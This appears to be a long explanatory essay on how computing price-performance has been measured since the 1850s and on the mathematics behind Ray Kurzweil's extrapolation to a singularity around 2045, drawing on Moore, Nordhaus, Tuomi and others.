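# Computing price-performance trends and the limits of extrapolating Moore's law to a singularity

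## Moore's law, price-performance and what is meant by a singularity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace. Gordon Moore, an American chemist and chip maker, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Price-performance is a broader measure, the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Component counts and price-performance have both grown enormously. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the growth of price-performance to a technological singularity around 2045, by which he means a period when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.

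### What Moore observed

An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many electronic components, chiefly transistors, on a single piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts with the cost of these components. Putting more of them on a chip lowers the cost of each by spreading the price of the silicon and packaging over more parts. But past a certain point, so many chips are faulty that the cost per working component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip, which changes over time. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

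Moore's original law was about cost as well as miniaturisation. In 1965 he expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth by 1970, while the chip design with the lowest cost per component grew from 50 components to about 1,000. The new chip would cost about twice as much as the old one, because it would have twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each. Moore therefore expected the number of components per chip to grow faster than the number per dollar.

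Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, analysed what had produced the growth. Sixteen yearly doublings since 1959 make a factor of about 65,000. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. The densest memory chips already had almost no waste left to remove, and he doubted that cleverer design could give more than another factor of four. He expected larger chips and finer lines to keep contributing as before. On their own they had produced a doubling about every 1.7 years, close to the doubling every two years that he now proposed for the end of the decade.

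The slower figure also reflected a change in the sample. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which have less densely packed components than memory chips.

Moore's 1975 paper shows how a limit can slow growth without stopping it, since one of three sources of improvement was running out. Moore added that chips, whose lines were then 5 micrometres wide, were still far from the sizes at which the charge on the electron or the atomic structure of matter would become an obstacle.

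Intel's *Press Kit* now gives the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The popular figure of eighteen months comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was estimating chip performance, not the number of components. Mollick (2006), a historian of the law, finds it odd that people in the industry praise it as a uniquely stable measure, given that Moore changed the doubling period after ten years.

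### Four quantities that people run together

House's eighteen months shows how easily people confuse a statement about one quantity with a statement about another. Moore's law in the strict sense concerns only the number of components per chip. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second, today measured in gigahertz, or billions per second. Computations per second depends on clock speed, how much work the processor completes at each step, how many parts of it work at once and how long they wait for data. Price-performance is computations per second divided by the price in constant dollars.

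Price-performance can rise or fall while Moore's law holds. Suppose a new chip has twice as many transistors as the old one, runs at the same clock speed and costs 50% more. If a program can use all the new chip's transistors, computations per second double and price-performance rises by a third. If the program can use only half of them, computations per second stay the same and price-performance falls by a third.

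Kurzweil has at times calculated the growth in computing power by multiplying the growth in transistor count by the growth in speed. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he reasons that every two years twice as many transistors fit on a chip and they run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in two years, or doubles every year. This conclusion holds as long as both premises do. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit area, an effect that engineers later made precise as Dennard scaling. Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, and transistor count has been a poor guide to speed since then.

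Kurzweil reasonably bases his main argument on price-performance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) prefers speed per unit cost because it takes in every kind of ingenuity, including smaller transistors, parallel processing, faster access to stored data and other improvements in the design of the whole computer. It also applies to machines that contain no transistors. However, it is harder to measure than the number of transistors, because someone has to decide which machines to compare, what counts as a computation and what each machine really cost.

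### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. Under exponential growth this time is constant, so a quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* years. Over two decades, small differences in *d* lead to large differences in total growth.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
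| 1 year | 20 | about 1,000,000 times |
| 2 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 3 years | 6.7 | about 100 times |

The same formula can be used in reverse to check published claims. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjustment for inflation. Over the 18 years to 2023, where his chart ends, that is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book.

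Sixteen months is longer than the doubling time Kurzweil gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote that the price-performance, speed and capacity of information technologies were doubling "about every year". Eighteen yearly doublings would have produced an increase of about 262,000-fold, some 23 times the 11,200-fold increase he reports. The comparison is rough because the 2005 statement covered a wider range of measures. Still, if the rate of growth itself rises, as his thesis holds, the doubling time should by now be shorter than a year.

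Few readers would spot a gap of that size on the chart, because its scale is logarithmic. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount, usually ten, instead of adding a fixed amount as on an ordinary scale. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line bends upwards if the doubling time shrinks and levels off if growth is coming to an end. This is by far the best way to show a quantity that has grown a trillionfold, but it also makes disagreements look smaller. Kurzweil's 2024 chart spans about eighteen powers of ten, and a 23-fold shortfall takes up less than one and a half of them.

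A pure exponential has no "knee of the curve", the point at which, according to Kurzweil, slow growth turns explosive. On an ordinary chart, the position of the bend depends on the choice of vertical scale, and on a logarithmic chart the bend disappears. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was just reaching the knee, and in 2024 he placed the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. There may well be a moment when cheap computing begins to change people's lives, but finding it requires looking at what computers can do, because the curve has the same shape everywhere.

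### Kurzweil's thesis

Kurzweil argues that information technologies improve exponentially, at a rate that itself rises, because people use each generation of tools to design the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and he sees Moore's law as the latest part of a trend that goes back to the 1880s. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists five technologies that have sustained the trend: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and a levelling-off, and as one approaches its limits another takes over, so the overall trend continues. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would succeed it. He forecasts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding form of the Turing test, in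 which judges cannot tell it from a person in a written conversation. He expects the singularity around 2045, when people will have merged with their machines and extended their minds many millions of times over.

The hardware trend supports only part of that forecast. Kurzweil himself described computing capacity in 2001 as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, which also requires software. Computing could therefore become cheap on schedule without leading to a singularity, and the trend could also slow after machines already had enough hardware for human-level intelligence.

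The year 2045 is the weakest part of Kurzweil's forecast. The research group AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, notes in its assessment *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he ties the date to when new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The group can see why something disruptive should have happened by then, but finds no clear reason why the disruption should come in 2045 rather than with the human-level machines forecast for the early 2030s.

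### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a definite value. Kurzweil uses the example of *y* = 1/*x*. As *x* shrinks towards zero, *y* grows beyond any finite number, and when *x* is zero, *y* is undefined.

Some growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity doubles in one year, again in the next six months, then in three months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The periods add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before the two years are over. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the formula reaches infinity is its finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any real quantity that follows such a formula must depart from it before that date.

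Exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because a quantity with a constant doubling time is finite at every date. The same is true of the double exponential, the faster curve that Kurzweil fits to computing, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. Its doubling time shrinks by a fixed proportion each calendar year, rather than with each doubling, so the quantity is still finite at every date.

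Kurzweil's technological singularity involves finite growth. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and in 2024 he again called the word a metaphor, for a change so radical that people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend it. Looser current uses of the term do not involve infinity either. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders say AI has already reached a turning point at which it drives change faster than people can keep up. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who think so, and quotes the scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that none of them has defined the term. Kurzweil's version is at least definite enough to examine, because it includes a date and a measured trend.

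The force of an argument about limits depends on whether a singularity means an infinite or a large finite amount of computing. If it meant an infinite amount, any ceiling would rule it out, and the Earth's finite number of atoms would be enough to refute it. A forecast that needs only a large finite amount is harder to refute, because the argument must show that the ceiling is below the amount required or that progress towards that amount will be too slow. Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling. In 2001 he expected matter and energy to limit computation within a couple of centuries, but not in the twenty-first century.

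If price-performance doubles at a steady rate, the height of any ceiling determines when growth stops. With a doubling every sixteen months from 2023, price-performance would be about 90,000 times higher by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. A ceiling at 1,000 times the 2023 level would stop growth after ten doublings, around 2036, nine years before that date. A ceiling at a billion times the 2023 level would stop it around 2063. At this rate, an error of a factor of ten in estimating the ceiling moves the date by less than four and a half years. A slowdown to a doubling every three years would leave price-performance in 2045 at about 160 times its 2023 level, even without a ceiling.

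The first question about the trend is whether the computing power that a dollar buys can keep growing forever. If it cannot, the second question is whether it can grow fast enough, for long enough, to supply the computing power that Kurzweil's forecast requires by 2045.

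## How a century of computing prices is measured

The American economist William Nordhaus made the longest-range careful estimate of how fast computing price-performance has grown. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, with a person calculating by hand.

Nordhaus sets manual calculation equal to one unit of computer power, which is roughly the power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a test in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add up columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs calculator, which was therefore six times as fast. The abacus is harder to rate because its speed depends so much on the user. In a Tokyo contest in 1946 an abacus champion beat the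 US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, which implies a speed of about four and a half units. But a user with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster than someone with pencil and paper, judging by the standards of Japanese licensing examinations.

### Linking one yardstick to the next

Until the Second World War, almost every commercial machine did nothing but add, so addition time is a fair measure of what it could do. Because addition time doesn't adequately measure a computer that runs programs, Nordhaus uses different tests for later machines and links the results through machines rated on both the old test and the new one. For example, if machine B is four times as fast as machine A on an old test, and machine C is five times as fast as B on a new one, this method rates C as twenty times as fast as A, even though A could never have run the new test.

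The roboticist Hans Moravec devised a measure that reaches from pencil and paper to modern computers. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The first bracket estimates how many bits an average operation delivers, given the machine's memory and its word length (the number of bits it handles at once). The second bracket is the average time per operation for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Memory enters only through its logarithm, so doubling it adds one bit to the first bracket.

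For computers from World War II until about 1975, Nordhaus uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight multiplied memory by the word length minus seven, then divided by the time spent on calculation, input and output. He took his mix of operations from 100 scientific and nine commercial programs, but his data have since disappeared. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft of the study, takes the square root of Knight's ratio, while the 2007 paper prints the ratio without the root. Quadrupling the memory therefore doubles a computer's power under the draft's formula but quadruples it under the one printed in 2007.

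Another measure is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which is the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction. It doesn't account for how much work each instruction does. Nordhaus's draft compares it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed or fuel economy.

For recent machines, Nordhaus prefers benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. The SPEC benchmark of 2000 includes chess, face recognition, data compression and a quantum physics problem. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extend his approach to 2022 by linking three versions of SPEC through machines tested on more than one version. They have to distinguish a chip's speed on a single task from the number of tasks it completes in a given time, because the two have grown at different rates since 2005.

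Two benchmarks can give different growth rates for the same machines. When Nordhaus compared two of them on 30 personal computers sold in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar rose by 24% a year on one and 38% on the other, and the publishers could not tell him why. Neither benchmark weights its tasks by how much they matter to users. Over the decade to 2002, his own index grew ten percentage points a year faster than one of these benchmarks. That gap compounds to a factor of 2.7, which is large in a study of a single decade but very small in a series that covers a trillionfold change.

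A larger worry is that small errors at each link might accumulate. Nordhaus checked this by timing arithmetic on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Weighted by Moravec's mix of operations, the average was 0.35 billionths of a second per operation, against 16 seconds by hand, so the Dell was about 46 billion times as fast. Moravec's formula also includes memory and word length, which raise the advantage to 470 billion. The chained index gives 410 billion. This agreement is reassuring for arithmetic, but the test cannot detect errors in how the index rates performance on chess or databases, which can't be calibrated against a clerk's speed.

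### From a price tag to a cost per computation

A machine's purchase price is not yet the cost of a computation, because the machine lasts for years. Nordhaus spreads the price over time by charging 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and he assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. He adds operating costs, which include labour, and divides by the work done:

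cost per unit = [0.2 × purchase price ÷ 2,000 + operating cost per hour] ÷ [3,600 × computer power]

A unit here is the work done in one second by one unit of computer power. A clerk needs a million seconds, or 278 hours, to do a million units. Nordhaus puts the cost at $458 in 2006 prices, which implies a wage of $1.65 an hour.

The assumptions are crude. Few people keep a personal computer for anywhere near ten years, and a depreciation rate of 40% would make the capital cost of modern machines two and a half times as high. But that would only reduce the improvement from a factor of seven trillion to about three trillion.

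The median machine of the 1940s delivered 1,670 units per second, so a job of a trillion units would have taken it 19 years of continuous running and cost about $26 million in 2006 prices. The median machine of 2000–2006 delivered 839 billion units per second and would have finished the same job in 1.2 seconds, for about a hundredth of a cent.

### A break in the 1940s

From manual calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006, computer power grew by a factor of about 2 trillion. The number of computations that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys rose by a factor of 7 trillion, and the number that an hour's wages buy rose by 73 trillion, because wages grew faster than prices. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 1.7 to 76 trillion.)

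Almost all the growth came after 1944, the year that a statistical test picks as the likeliest date of a break in the trend, although the test cannot rule out the neighbouring years. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, for which the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. His regression gives these rates for the fall in the cost of computing, here converted into doubling times for price-performance:

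| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

The pre-war rate is so low that it cannot be distinguished from zero in the data. After the war, the doubling time lengthened for four decades, then fell sharply. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Growth was extremely fast throughout the post-war period, but its rate did not rise steadily, which is a problem for any curve that assumes it did.

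### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. The speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, explains that each dot is a price-performance leader of its day. Many other products would fall below the line.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson publishes updated versions of the chart. His *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) describes some of the machines on it, including one used for the 1890 US census, one used to break German ciphers in the Second World War, and one that predicted Eisenhower's election victory in 1952 (Jurvetson misdates it to 1956). His *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) extends the series to 128 years. The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book covers a shorter period, from 1939 to 2023, and ends with a Google computer that performs 130 billion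 calculations per second per dollar.

Nordhaus finds the sharpest change of pace in the whole record during World War II. Kurzweil, by contrast, emphasizes how smooth the line is. At an event for the film Transcendent Man, he said that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had not affected it.

### Why the pre-war years look so different

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, which would be an increase by a factor of about 10,000. Nordhaus's regression gives a factor of about 12 for the same period, with most of the growth after 1945.

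The two growth figures differ by a factor of more than 800, and poor data cannot account for a gap that wide. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Even so, estimates for the same early machine differ by at most a factor of three.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each series counts as a cost. Nordhaus includes the operator's wages, and before World War II someone had to work a calculator for as long as it ran. The median machine of 1900–1939 was 18 times as fast as a clerk, but a computation on it still cost a fifth as much as one done by hand, because the machine cost money and its operator earned more than a clerk had in 1850. Kurzweil's chart counts only the price of the machine. A clerk has no purchase price, so the chart cannot include manual calculation,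 the baseline that makes pre-war progress look so modest.

The choice of early machines also affects the trend. The chart in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* starts with Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design that nobody had built. Starting a series with a large, slow and expensive machine makes later progress look faster. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 census read 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test, far faster than any other method, but it could only count, not subtract or multiply. Its "calculations per second" therefore depend on what counts as a calculation. Because the early part of the chart has so few machines, each such decision can change the slope of the trend line.

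Keeping only the record-setting machines also makes a series smoother, because the line can never fall. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* uses only the best performance at each date. This is a sensible way to study what technology makes possible, but a poor guide to what people typically buy. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the AI chips bought at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, while chips with up to 3.6 trillion were available. The fastest machine is not usually the best value, either. Nordhaus calculated that a supercomputer IBM listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

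Even under the frontier rule, however, the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation. Nordhaus's break therefore looks real, at least for general arithmetic, and the claim that today's exponential growth began in the 1890s is weak. From 1945 the two series show similar growth, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends only on that period. His larger claim, that the trend survives each change of technology, loses some support because the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits all fall within about three decades, and the trend has relied on microprocessors ever since.

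The logarithmic scale makes errors in the data look small, just as it does disagreements. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* describes badly conflicting figures for recent hardware, and suggests that points accurate only to within a factor of a thousand may be good enough on a long enough chart. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, apparently because it was mislabelled. An error that shifts every point equally doesn't change the doubling time, but it would make an estimate of when $1,000 will buy the computing power of a brain badly wrong, because that estimate depends on the level of the line as well as its slope.

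### Tuomi's objection

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi doubts that even the post-war record is exponential. He argues that people have made Moore's law appear to hold by changing its meaning and choosing their data. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Tuomi also shows that chart-makers can choose very different dates for the same chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or perhaps to 1983, when its sales peaked.

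Kurzweil defended the exponential in a 2003 reply, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* He argues from price-performance over many decades, so a few slow years for one company's chips barely weaken his case. Tuomi's own figures also support a long-run exponential better than he allows. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is just over 14 doublings in 29 years, or about one every two years, Moore's 1975 rate. The popular eighteen-month version is far off because it would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on the Pentium 4.

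Tuomi is right, though, that transistor counts grew unevenly and that what they measured changed. Processors caught up at the end of the 1990s largely because Intel moved fast memory onto the same chip. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and another, released a couple of months later with memory on board, had 19 million. Transistor counts can therefore double steadily even when the added transistors do a different job.

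Tuomi's halving times for computer prices are too long. Economists often adjust these prices for quality with "hedonic" models, which estimate what buyers pay for features such as memory and processor speed. Tuomi reports that in studies up to about 1990, prices fell by 20 to 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23. Tuomi instead gives 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times of a quantity that grows by 20 or 30% a year.

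The same slip affects Tuomi's figures for desktop computers. Their quality-adjusted prices fell by 41% a year between 1994 and 1999, which he gives as a halving every 24 months. The correct figure is 16 months, so prices in those years fell faster than the eighteen-month rule he rejects would predict. But they took about three and a half years to halve between 1976 and 1989, so his point about irregularity stands. His point about method also stands, because another study he cites found a fall of only 17% a year in the late 1990s.

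Nordhaus's index falls faster than most hedonic ones. He puts the decline at 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002, compared with 37 or 38% in other academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s. Part of the reason is that his index measures the cost of raw computation, and a computer contains much else. In late 2005 a Dell machine with a $218 processor sold for $809. The rest of the price covered things like disks, ports, software and assembly, which probably did not become cheaper as quickly. The cost of raw computation is more relevant to forecasts of the hardware available to machine intelligence, though the slower indices are probably closer to what an ordinary buyer got for the money.

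### Software, memory, networks and usefulness

Nordhaus leaves out both the cost of software and what it contributes. Better programs can make the same hardware far more productive, but new software can also use up the gains from faster hardware. Tuomi quotes Gordon Moore's complaint that many things took longer under Windows 95 on a 196 MHz processor than under Windows 3.1 on a 60 MHz one.

A single index also hides differences in how fast the parts of a computer have improved. Between the 1940s and 2000–2006, the computer power of Nordhaus's median machine grew by a factor of about 500 million, but its fast memory grew by a factor of only about 4.4 million. The modern machine therefore had less than a hundredth as much memory per unit of power as the early one. Price-performance in computations per second overstates the progress for tasks that have to hold a lot of data at once.

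The measure also leaves out network connections, reliability, size and portability. Nordhaus thinks such omissions make his figures understate the improvement. Modern computers do things that were impossible at any price in 1900, so an index built on today's tasks would have shown an even faster fall in cost. This is a fair argument about the range of tasks computers can do, but it doesn't establish how much each extra computation is worth.

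People put computing to its most valuable uses first. As it gets cheaper, they add less valuable uses, stopping when the next one is worth no more than it costs. Nordhaus therefore concludes that as the cost of computation fell, the value of the last computation people bought probably fell about as quickly. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so decades of rapid growth in computer power had little effect on the overall economy until late in the century.

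## Kurzweil's growth equations and the rival curves

Kurzweil bases his forecast on a formula he fitted to the price-performance of past machines, and offers a small mathematical model to explain the formula's shape. Both appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The model has three variables: *V*, the calculations per second that a unit of money buys; *W*, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; and *t*, time.

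### Knowledge and computers

The model starts by making price-performance proportional to knowledge:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

It then makes the growth of knowledge proportional to price-performance, because people use computers to design better computers:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. The solution is an exponential, *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the initial knowledge. Price-performance also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of 0.693/(*c*₁*c*₂).

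Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If a new circuit doubles a computer's speed and a new algorithm triples it, the computer becomes six times as fast, rather than the four times that adding the two gains would give.

The second equation is harder to defend. It implies that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If each discovery is harder than the last, the yield falls. If, for example, d*W*/d*t* is proportional to the square root of *W*, knowledge keeps growing, but only as the square of time rather than exponentially, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

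Leaving out the constants, all these cases fit one equation, d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*. If *a* is less than 1, the doubling time lengthens. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential. If *a* is greater than 1, *W* reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing in Kurzweil's reasoning fixes *a* at exactly 1. Innovations multiplying, as he describes, would raise *a*, and discoveries getting harder would lower it.

Growth can look exponential for a long time even if *a* isn't exactly 1. With *a* = 0.99, each doubling takes 0.7% longer than the last, so after forty doublings, a trillionfold increase, the doubling time is only about a third longer than at the start.

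Harder discoveries can slow research on intelligence even more than this. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of papers for and against the singularity, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti add up the gaps between a machine's performance and full intelligence on every component that researchers have identified. Each gap shrinks over time, but some lines of research reveal a new component. If 60% of them do so every five years, the total gap widens over a century, even though work on every known component is going well. If new components become rarer and less important, the total gap stays roughly level instead of closing. Plebe and Perconti concede that they have no decisive argument that research must go this way. Their model describes what machines can do and does not cover the price of computing.

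### Adding money

The basic model gives a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil's data show a shrinking one: three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by the end. He therefore adds a fourth variable, *N*, for the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially:

*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources multiplied by price-performance:

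d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

The solution is a double exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*)]

In this solution *W*₀ is only a scaling constant. The growth rate of knowledge at any moment is *c*₁*c*₂*N*, so it is proportional to spending. If spending levels off, as it must if it cannot outgrow the economy for ever, the model reduces to simple exponential growth.

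The 2001 version of the model contains a slip at this step. Kurzweil wrote the solution, omitting some constants, as (*b*^*t*)^*t* and called it a double exponential. That expression equals *b*^(*t*²), whose growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution, and the slip does not affect the formula Kurzweil fitted to the data.

### The fitted formula

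For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, Kurzweil's formula is:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. In 1900 the inner exponent is zero, so the outer exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the outer exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula is a double exponential because the outer exponent, apart from the fixed −11, is multiplied by 3.4 every century.

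Kurzweil's dates follow from this formula. For 2023 the inner power is 3.4^1.23, or 4.505. Six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. By the formula, then, $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, which is Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. On his own later chart, the real figure for that year is little more than a hundredth of this. For 2049 the same steps give an exponent of 26.16, and Kurzweil takes 10^26 calculations per second as the capacity of the whole human race, at ten billion brains. The formula also implies that one cent buys the capacity of one brain in 2037.

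The estimate of the brain's computing capacity has a limited effect on the predicted dates. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2001 and 10^16 in 2005, and gave the same dates both times. He also considers a much more detailed simulation that models the behaviour of every connection between neurons and needs about 10^19 calculations per second. The formula reaches that level in 2031, so a thousandfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only eight or nine years.

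The assumption that growth keeps accelerating matters more. The formula's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. If price-performance had kept the formula's pace of 2000, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2026 and the human race's in 2066. Acceleration brings the first date forward by about three years and the second by nearly eighteen.

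The forecast also depends partly on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil noted in 2001 that his figures for 2000 and later assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he estimated were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He reckoned that a 100-fold improvement took about six years at the rate of progress then.

The formula also allows a rough check on the model. Its growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, so it about doubled between 1945 and 2000. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, resources for computing should have about doubled too. But on Nordhaus's figures, the share of the American capital stock made up of computers, software and office equipment rose 23-fold over those years, and the total stock also grew. Capital stock is only a stand-in for Kurzweil's *N*, but a gap this wide suggests that extra spending produced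 far less acceleration than the model implies, as one would expect if discoveries had been getting harder.

### Curves that reach infinity

Kurzweil's appendix also considers the case where *a* is greater than 1. Solving d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* by separating the variables gives:

*W* = [(*a* − 1)(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/(*a* − 1))

*T* is a date fixed by the starting value of *W*. As *t* approaches *T*, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because its exponent is negative, *W* goes to infinity.

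Growth reaches a singularity in finite time if *a* is even slightly above 1, because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite total. Each doubling of *W* takes 2^(1 − *a*) times as long as the one before. For *a* = 2, this factor is one half, and the doubling times add up to twice the first one. For *a* = 1.1, the factor is about 0.93, so the doubling times shrink much more slowly, but their sum is still finite.

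Kurzweil's own argument that innovations multiply leads to an even more explosive equation. If each addition to knowledge multiplies the rate of discovery by a fixed factor, then d*W*/d*t* = *C*^*W* with *C* greater than 1. Starting from *W* = 0, the solution is *W* = −ln(1 − *t* ln *C*)/ln *C*, which rises slowly for most of its course and then reaches infinity at *t* = 1/ln *C*. His model therefore stays finite only because of the assumption he calls conservative.

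Kurzweil rejects the curves that reach infinity because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason is not enough to reject them. Finite matter and energy rule out following a hyperbola all the way to *T*, but they also rule out following a double exponential or a plain exponential forever. Any of these curves could describe growth well until it reaches some limit.

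To get a double exponential without bringing in money, Kurzweil turns to networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network with *n* users is proportional to *n*². Kurzweil thinks this too high, because a doubling of the internet would raise its value to him by much less than double. He prefers *n* log *n*. If knowledge behaves like such a network, its growth rate becomes:

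d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^*t*), which solves the equation only without its first term. The full solution is smaller by a constant factor but has the same shape. If the model used Metcalfe's *n*² instead of *n* log *n*, d*W*/d*t* would be proportional to *W*² and *W* would reach infinity at a finite date. Whether the curve grows very fast but stays finite or becomes infinite therefore depends on how much a network gains from each extra user, for which Kurzweil makes a plausible guess.

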